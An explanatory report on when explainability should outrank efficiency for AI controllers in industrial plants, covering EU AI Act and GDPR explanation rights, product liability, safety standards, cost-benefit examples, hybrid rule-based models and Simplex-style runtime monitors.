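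A safety component is meant to reduce a danger, or would create one if it failed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

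The Omnibus puts this distinction into the Act itself. Systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or quality control aren't safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A chiller controller whose failure would only waste electricity would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The controller that vented gas in the hypothetical chemical plant would be a safety component, but high-risk only if it belonged to a product, such as a pressure vessel, that needs an outside assessment.

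The sensitive uses listed in Annex III that matter most to industry are the management of workers and safety components in infrastructure such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Making rubber, steel or chemicals isn't on the list, so a controller in one of those plants can usually be classed as high-risk only through Annex I.

In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk. A program that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, because it doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it.

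The examples for electricity grids are harder to apply. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown is high-risk, while one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not, and many systems fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to possible harm isn't direct, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

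These examples give owners a reason to install independent protection, such as a device that closes a feed valve at high pressure. This protection makes the plant safer, and it may keep the AI system out of the high-risk class. But the owner may then have no duty under the AI Act to log what the system did. Without those logs, it would be harder to investigate an accident that the device wasn't designed to prevent.

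### Logs, instructions and a stop button

Four articles of the EU AI Act come closest to requiring explainability: Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on information for users, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 86 on explanations to people affected by a decision. The first three bind the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and protect the deployer, the company that uses it.

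Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. The article lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. A controller could therefore record its alarms and valve movements but not the 50 sensor values behind each one, and its supplier could argue that this is enough. The article also doesn't expressly require anyone to keep old versions of the model. Without them, an investigator could read what happened but couldn't replay it.

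Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, what could reduce it, and any foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

A neural network can meet these conditions. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one way to supply the information Article 13 requires. A supplier might add a list of influential readings, like the one on VIPER's second screen. Article 13 sets no minimum faithfulness for such a list, but it does require instructions to be correct. An inspector could therefore object to heatmaps that highlight the same corner of every wafer, though she would have to choose her own test for them.

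Technical standards may eventually provide a test. Companies that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), only three of these standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available as drafts in May 2026. Most of the others were still in preparation.

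Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who supervise the system to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it in a safe state. For a distillation column, a safe halt may mean handing the valves back to the old control system, because freezing them in place could be dangerous. The provider must also help supervisors stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output.

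Supervisors can do all this with a black box if it has good displays and a tested way to take over. The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room for systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to get information from suppliers. Suppose a plant buys a general-purpose AI system and uses it to decide when a gas boiler must shut down. If this makes the system high-risk, the plant becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier must then hand over the necessary documentation, disclose known ways the system fails, and give the plant access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably do so, so a plant should check the terms before it buys.

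### Why machinery has its own rules

Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to robots and other machines. Before the Omnibus, a machine's AI safety system could have come under both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Legislators used the Omnibus to move machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI systems that perform a safety function in a machine.

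The Omnibus is meant to keep the level of protection the same. It requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on logs, transparency and oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements, which start in January 2027.

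Those requirements single out systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that they use machine learning and their behaviour can change. If such a system performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer also has to make sure of the following:

- The system can't make the machine act outside its defined task and space.
- People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
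- The system records data on its safety-related decisions, and these records remain available for a year.

It is less clear whether the rules cover a network that learned everything before sale and no longer changes.

The Regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation in its ergonomics rules. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. A robot could meet this requirement with a display that reads "slowing down: person within two metres". The operator would learn what triggered the action, which is probably what she needs at that moment, but not how the network recognised a person.

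The manufacturer keeps the decision records to prove to a national authority that the machine complies with the Regulation. An injured worker has no right under this rule to see them and would have to rely on the authority or a court.

### Who can demand an explanation?

EU data protection law gives individuals a stronger claim. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

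The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that a firm could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

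This ruling doesn't ban black-box models either, since a program can find counterfactuals for any model it can run. But the word "actually" should rule out an explanation that doesn't match the model. A firm can still choose which of several true counterfactuals to give, so a court's power to investigate beyond the explanation matters as much as the explanation itself.

The packer whom a scheduling system moved to nights could probably use this right. Her packing rate is personal data, the system made a decision about her, and a change to night work could affect her significantly enough to qualify. A casting supplier whose parts a camera rejects could not use it, because measurements of castings aren't personal data. The injured fitter has a weak case. Even if the robot's camera filmed him, the arm's movement is hard to describe as the kind of decision about him that the GDPR covers.

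Article 86 of the AI Act adds a similar right: people can ask a deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it would also help the packer if a manager had moved her on the system's advice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

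The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A household that loses power because of a faulty grid controller can't invoke it, and neither can someone hurt by a lift. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited effect alongside the GDPR.

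It is also somewhat unclear when the right begins. The Omnibus postponed the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose general start date was 2 August 2026. Until the classification rules apply in December 2027, an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

The packer might have no claim under Article 86 if her employer had written the whole scheduling rule by hand, because simple software that only follows human-written rules isn't AI under the Act. She could still use the GDPR.

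### Making opacity expensive

For people injured by a machine, the Product Liability Directive will often matter more than any right to an explanation. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very difficult if the AI system is a black box.

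The Directive eases the burden in two steps:

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose what it has to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
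2. Sometimes the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, especially because the product is technically complex. If she can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume it. The same goes for the link between the defect and the injury.

The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed. If it can't because its system is opaque, it can end up paying for injuries the system didn't cause. Suppose a company's robots are involved in ten injuries a year, each leading to a claim for €300,000, and the controller was at fault in two of them. With good records and a controller its engineers can analyse, the company wins the other eight cases and pays €600,000. With a controller nobody can analyse, claimants show that a defect was likely in six cases, and the company can't disprove any of them, so it pays €1.8 million.

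In this example, the opaque controller costs €1.2 million more a year. If its better performance adds €2 million in profit, the company can keep selling it and pay the claims. If it adds €500,000, the company has a financial reason to switch to a readable controller. The Directive leaves this choice to the manufacturer, who is also best placed to know how much accuracy the switch would lose.

The extra cost depends both on whether the model is interpretable and on what the company can prove about the accident. A manufacturer might use a replay to show that an opaque network was not at fault, but without any logs it could be unable to disprove anything, even if its model is a rule list.

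The incentive is limited because only individuals can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property they use exclusively for work. A factory that loses a week's production to a faulty controller has to rely on its contract with the supplier. A packer who is assigned an unfair shift cannot claim compensation under the Directive either.

### A broader duty in South Korea

South Korea's framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a more direct duty to explain. It covers "high-impact" systems in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water and the safety of nuclear facilities, as well as decisions such as hiring. Providers must have a plan for explaining a system's final results and the main criteria behind them, and for giving an overview of the training data. They must also ensure that people supervise the system and keep records of their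 safety measures.

In this respect the law goes further than the EU's, since Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. But the company has to explain results only as far as is technically feasible. A supplier that chose a model nobody can explain could argue that very little is feasible, even if an interpretable model would have worked just as well. The wording doesn't expressly require the supplier to show that it looked for one. A European manufacturer gains less from arguing that its product is too complex to explain, because that complexity helps the injured person obtain the presumption.

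### What safety engineers accept as evidence

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes operational explainability, for users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, from explainability for developers, certifiers and accident investigators. Pilots need relevant, reliable information in time to act. Engineers and investigators need far more detail, but they can take months to study it.

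A plant could adopt the same division. The vent's operator would see that pressure is rising and that the vent will open in 20 seconds, while the firm would store the readings and the network version for any investigation. EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it is less useful for a controller that runs alone.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, is also based on the needs of different groups. It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and the aims each method can serve. A plant could use it to write an explainability requirement, but it doesn't set a pass mark or specify which type of model to buy.

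In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies list poor explainability among the risks because it makes errors harder to diagnose. They mainly recommend human oversight, testing and a way to keep operating safely when the AI fails, and they warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

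Engineers who design protective systems work to older and stricter rules. The central standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels by how rarely a system may fail dangerously. At level 2, a protective function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show a failure rate below r per hour, a system must run for about 3/r hours without a dangerous failure. Proving level 2 from experience alone would therefore take about three million hours, or about 340 years for one machine.

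The standard therefore requires evidence of how engineers built the software as well as how it performed. Engineers must trace each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to a part of the design, and each part to a test. Independent assessors then review the work. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels.

A readable controller fits this process well. An assessor can trace the danger of a burst tank to the rule "if the pressure is above 9 bar, open the vent", and test that rule just above and below 9 bar. In a neural network, no single weight corresponds to the requirement, so the assessor can trace it only to the network as a whole. An interpretable model can still fail the assessment, since its curves may come from bad data, but its supplier has much less to prove by other means.

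ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, describes another solution, in which AI controls the equipment and a conventional safety function keeps it within safe limits. Yokkaichi and Fadhili use a similar arrangement. This design lets the assessor concentrate on the safety function, but she must still check that it covers every serious hazard the AI could cause and that the AI can't disable it.

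## When should explainability outrank efficiency?

The main European rules don't require interpretable models, so a plant's owner usually has to decide whether one is worth its cost. A hypothetical plant shows how to work this out.

The plant has 200 real faults a year. A black-box detector catches 95% of them and an interpretable detector 93%, so the interpretable one misses 4 more. Each missed fault costs €50,000, so choosing the interpretable detector costs the plant an extra €200,000 a year.

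The interpretable detector also has two benefits. Its readable reasons save technicians 20 minutes on each of 1,000 alarms, which is worth €30,000 at €90 an hour. Engineers who can read the model are also more likely to notice a systematic error, such as a detector that rates pumps as safe because someone used to inspect them every week. Suppose the yearly chance of an undetected systematic error is 4% with the black box and 2% with the interpretable model. If such an error would cost L, the interpretable model pays when

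30,000 + 0.02 × L > 200,000

so L has to be more than €8.5 million. An error that led to 20 more missed faults would cost only €1 million, and the black box would be the better choice. An error that wrecked a reactor and stopped production for months could cost far more than €8.5 million.

### Which inputs matter most?

The table shows how large L would have to be if one input were half or twice as large.

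| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Extra faults missed (4) | €3.5 million | €18.5 million |
| Cost of a missed fault (€50,000) | €3.5 million | €18.5 million |
| Time saved per alarm (20 minutes) | €9.25 million | €7 million |
| Cut in the chance of a systematic error (2 percentage points) | €17 million | €4.25 million |

The time saved on alarms makes little difference. The accuracy gap matters much more, and in this example it is large for sensor records. The interpretable detector misses 14 faults a year, 40% more than the black box's 10. On the TabArena datasets, an EBM's classification error was only about 6% higher than LightGBM's. If missed faults rose in the same proportion, the plant would miss 0.6 more a year with the interpretable model. That would cost €30,000, exactly what the model saves on alarms, so it would be worth using even if a systematic error cost little.

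The cut in systematic errors matters just as much, but it is a guess. Caruana's pneumonia study shows that people can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model, but in the apartment-price experiment, people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing its large errors. An owner who prefers the black box can therefore justify it by assuming a cut of one percentage point, and a supplier of interpretable models can justify those by assuming four.

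### Three kinds of priority at one plant

If explainability is one weighted goal among several, whether it outranks efficiency depends on the calculation. An owner can also give it extra weight, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does for safety. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), regulators can favour a safety measure by rejecting it only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The underlying test comes from a court case about the roof and sides of a mine road. HSE explains that the court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

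Suppose a systematic error would cost €5 million. The interpretable model's benefits are then worth €130,000 a year, against a cost of €200,000. The black box is better on these figures alone, but an owner willing to pay up to three times the benefit would choose the interpretable model. This extra weight makes sense if missed faults only cost money, but if they also injure people, either choice carries a safety risk.

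If the plant sets a minimum requirement for explainability, the choice of model depends on how strict that requirement is. The plant might require that an engineer can find out within a day which readings caused or prevented any alarm. A black box could meet this requirement if the plant keeps each version of the model and can rerun it. If the plant instead requires a reviewer to check the whole model before it goes into use, the black box fails, and the plant gives up €170,000 a year in return for fewer systematic errors.

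Lexical priority leads to a much worse result. An alarm that sounds whenever vibration passes a single threshold is easier to understand than either detector, so the plant would have to choose it even if it caught only 120 of the 200 faults. Missed faults would then cost €3.5 million a year more than with the black box.

### What the sum leaves out

Suppose a systematic error would release gas over a neighbouring street and cause €8 million of damage. The owner gains €170,000 a year by choosing the black box, while the neighbours' expected loss rises by €160,000. The black box therefore produces a net gain of €10,000, but the neighbours get none of the benefit and never agreed to the risk.

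HSE's approach to industrial risk avoids this result by setting a limit on risk and having regulators compare costs and benefits below it. The limit reflects the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, so a risk above it is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE suggests a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE says these limits rarely matter in practice, because most industries do much better.

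These limits concern death, but the same structure could work for explanations. Explanations are worth including because people can have a claim to them even when a decision is correct and costs them no money. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) uses the term "explanatory harm" for the injustice of important decisions about someone's life that are opaque and hard to question. The packer whose scheduling system moved her to nights suffers this harm if nobody can tell her why. The plant would count her in its calculation only if she resigned or sued.

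Employment law already recognises some claims of this kind, whether or not giving reasons saves the employer money. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes a French duty to explain why an employment contract is ending, and says that duties to inform the other party come from the principle of good faith. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) describes the EU's proposed directive on platform work as requiring written reasons for individual decisions, so that workers could discuss them with a human representative.

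A cost-benefit analysis could include a monetary value for giving people reasons. HSE puts such a value on preventing a death, about £1 million in 2001, but it also sets an upper limit on the risk. A monetary value helps a regulator compare safety measures, but it doesn't settle whether an owner may impose a risk on someone else or refuse to give them reasons.

A right to reasons can still achieve very little. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) warns that such rights can create an "illusion of remedy", and that individual privacy rights have placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. It calls for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users. For a plant, this favours a requirement that applies before anyone complains, with records that a works council or inspector can use on the packer's behalf.

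### What if the less accurate model injures more people?

The hardest objection to requiring an interpretable model is that it may miss more faults, and so injure more workers. Suppose it misses four more faults a year than the alternative, and one missed fault in 100 injures a worker. That would mean one more injury every 25 years at one plant, or two a year across 50 similar plants. The injured workers could say that the plant sacrificed their safety so that others could have explanations. A right to protection from harm can therefore count against an explainability requirement as well as for it.

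In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compare a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and explains nothing with a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain every decision. They think most people would hesitate to trust the tool, but cite no survey. Even if they are right, trusting the doctor would mean 150 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 20. The explanations would have to help people catch 130 of those errors to make the doctor as safe as the tool.

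At the plant, the interpretable model is safer overall if a systematic error would injure more than two people. If an error would injure N people, the model prevents 0.02 × N injuries a year on average and adds 0.04. If an exploding boiler would injure ten people, for example, the model prevents 0.2 injuries a year, five times as many as it adds.

Engineers can estimate from tests how many more faults an interpretable model would miss, given enough faults, but they can only guess how much it would reduce systematic errors. If tests clearly show that an interpretable model would lead to more injuries, and nobody can point to a plausible systematic error that it would reveal, a plant shouldn't have to use it. The plant can still keep the readings and every version of the model, and let an outside expert rerun the models on those readings, because none of this makes the detector miss more faults.

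### When is a strict requirement justified?

Severe or irreversible harm, such as a death, is the clearest reason to require a model that people can check in advance. Wasted electricity is a weaker reason because the owner can refund its cost. HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly when the harm would be irreversible.

The case for explainability is also stronger when test data is scarce. If a new type of reactor has had only six recorded faults, engineers can't tell whether a black-box model would catch 95% of faults or 80%, so its accuracy advantage is mostly unproven. They can still check an interpretable model against what they know about the reactor.

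Drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change, makes even a long test record less useful. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, warns that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. If a replacement sensor reads 3°C too high, an engineer with an additive model can see how much that error changes each prediction. With a black box, she may need many tests to find out.

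Explanations are also worth more when the people affected can use them to contest a decision, as the packer can.

The case for requiring explainability is weaker when a system's actions can be reversed quickly and easily. A poor chiller setting wastes a little energy, and the controller can correct it five minutes later. Ramachandram and colleagues accept that low-stakes uses may not need interpretability. They add that in emergencies such as a stroke, a short explanation may be better than a complete one that delays treatment.

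The case for explainability is also weaker when the outcome is easy to check. If a camera rejects a casting as too narrow, a worker can check the width with a gauge in seconds without knowing how the network measured it.

These conditions can conflict. A reactor controller may cause irreversible harm, but it may also act within a second, too fast for anyone to read an explanation first. The requirement here should cover checks before the system goes into use and records for investigators afterwards.

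### Letting readable rules decide the easy cases

A plant can combine an interpretable model with a black box. In such a hybrid model, readable rules handle the cases they cover and the black box handles the rest. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) describes an early version, in which rules replace an existing black box on part of the data.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) describes models in which rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. The user sets the minimum share of cases that the rules must decide. One of the paper's methods first finds the best rules for that share, then trains the black box with extra weight on the remaining cases. On two of the three datasets, about employment and income, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy, though none of the datasets was industrial. Reviewers could approve those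 rules in advance and spend their time on the other 30%.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, measured how much is lost by using a similar design for donated kidneys. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Staff offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. If they expect this to take too long, they can offer it out of sequence, skipping patients higher on the list.

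The models estimate p, the chance that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence at 1, and the cost of needlessly taking a kidney out of sequence at 0.5. Keeping it in sequence is therefore better when

1 − p < 0.5 × p

which means when p is above two thirds.

They used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each estimate has a 99% confidence interval, and a model makes a decision only if the whole interval is above or below two thirds. For example, the tree's interval for one group of badly scarred kidneys was 3% to 7%, so the tree would take them out of sequence. Its interval for another group was 49% to 71%, so it made no decision. If neither model makes a decision, or their decisions conflict, the case goes to a reviewer.

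The table shows the average cost per kidney on 21,574 test cases. XGBoost, the black box used for comparison, also stood in for the human reviewer.

| How the readable models decided | Share of kidneys | Cost with readable rules | Cost with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both made the same decision | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree decided | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set decided | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
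| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | sent to XGBoost | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

Readable rules decided 93.5% of cases, and the average cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one readable model was confident. If XGBoost had handled those cases too, the rules would still have decided 79.4% of cases, and the average cost would have been only about 3% higher than with XGBoost alone.

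The difference could matter to patients. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that went unused, the readable design flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Some of the additional 159 might have reached a patient, though not all would have.

These losses in accuracy are measured against past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. Readable rules let reviewers look for such mistakes by checking 113 rules instead of thousands of cases. Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare the rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past practice assumed. This was only a demonstration, and the rules still need a fuller clinical review. The study used only past records, so it doesn't show how well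 human reviewers would handle the deferred cases.

A plant could use the same design for maintenance alarms, where an engineer has time to examine the unclear ones, but an engineer couldn't review unclear cases in time for a controller that acts every ten seconds. The share of cases that rules decide can also overstate how explainable the system is. If most disputes and accidents arise from the unclear cases, the people affected will often face a black-box decision.

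### Keeping a black box within limits

For fast controllers, engineers can let a black box run the system most of the time and restrict what it can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that combines a high-performance controller that need not be trusted, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system nears danger. *ADMITBench* (2026) notes that a later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even when engineers have no access to the controller's internals.

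The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a tank must stay below 10 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per second, and the backup needs six seconds to open a vent. The monitor then has to take over at 9.4 bar. If the vent takes 20 seconds to open, the monitor has to take over at 8 bar, and the black box loses much of the range where it might have saved energy. An engineer can check this calculation without knowing anything about the neural network, but the result depends on 0.1 bar per second being the true maximum.

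Process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, but standard methods for training controllers within limits mostly satisfy them only on average, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats verified limits as a practical addition to testing when engineers can't verify the whole learned system.

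Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, where the backup prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. They warn that switching between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adds that the black box can act freely only in conditions from which engineers can prove the backup can recover. Filters that correct the black box's actions one by one avoid switching but can make the controls jitter.

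Engineers can also test a controller before they let it run. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that approves a controller, rejects it or leaves the decision open, in which case a conventional controller runs the process. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of an agreed set of normal and difficult conditions. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the program approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers, and 4.4% of those it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. Even 4.4% is far too high for a dangerous process without independent protection.

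Such protection also raises the break-even cost of an error at the invented plant. Suppose a simple vibration alarm, separate from the detector, halves the chance of an undetected systematic error with either model, to 2% with the black box and 1% with the interpretable model. The error would then have to cost more than €17 million, instead of €8.5 million, for the interpretable model to pay off.

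Limits work only for harms that someone can name and measure. When the invented chemical plant's controller vented gas over a contractor, a pressure monitor would not have stopped it, because venting lowers the pressure. Engineers could have added a rule against venting while anyone was downwind, if they had thought of it. A plant can also cap the night shifts that its scheduling system gives each packer, and a works council can easily check the cap, but a packer who gets the maximum every month would still want to know why.
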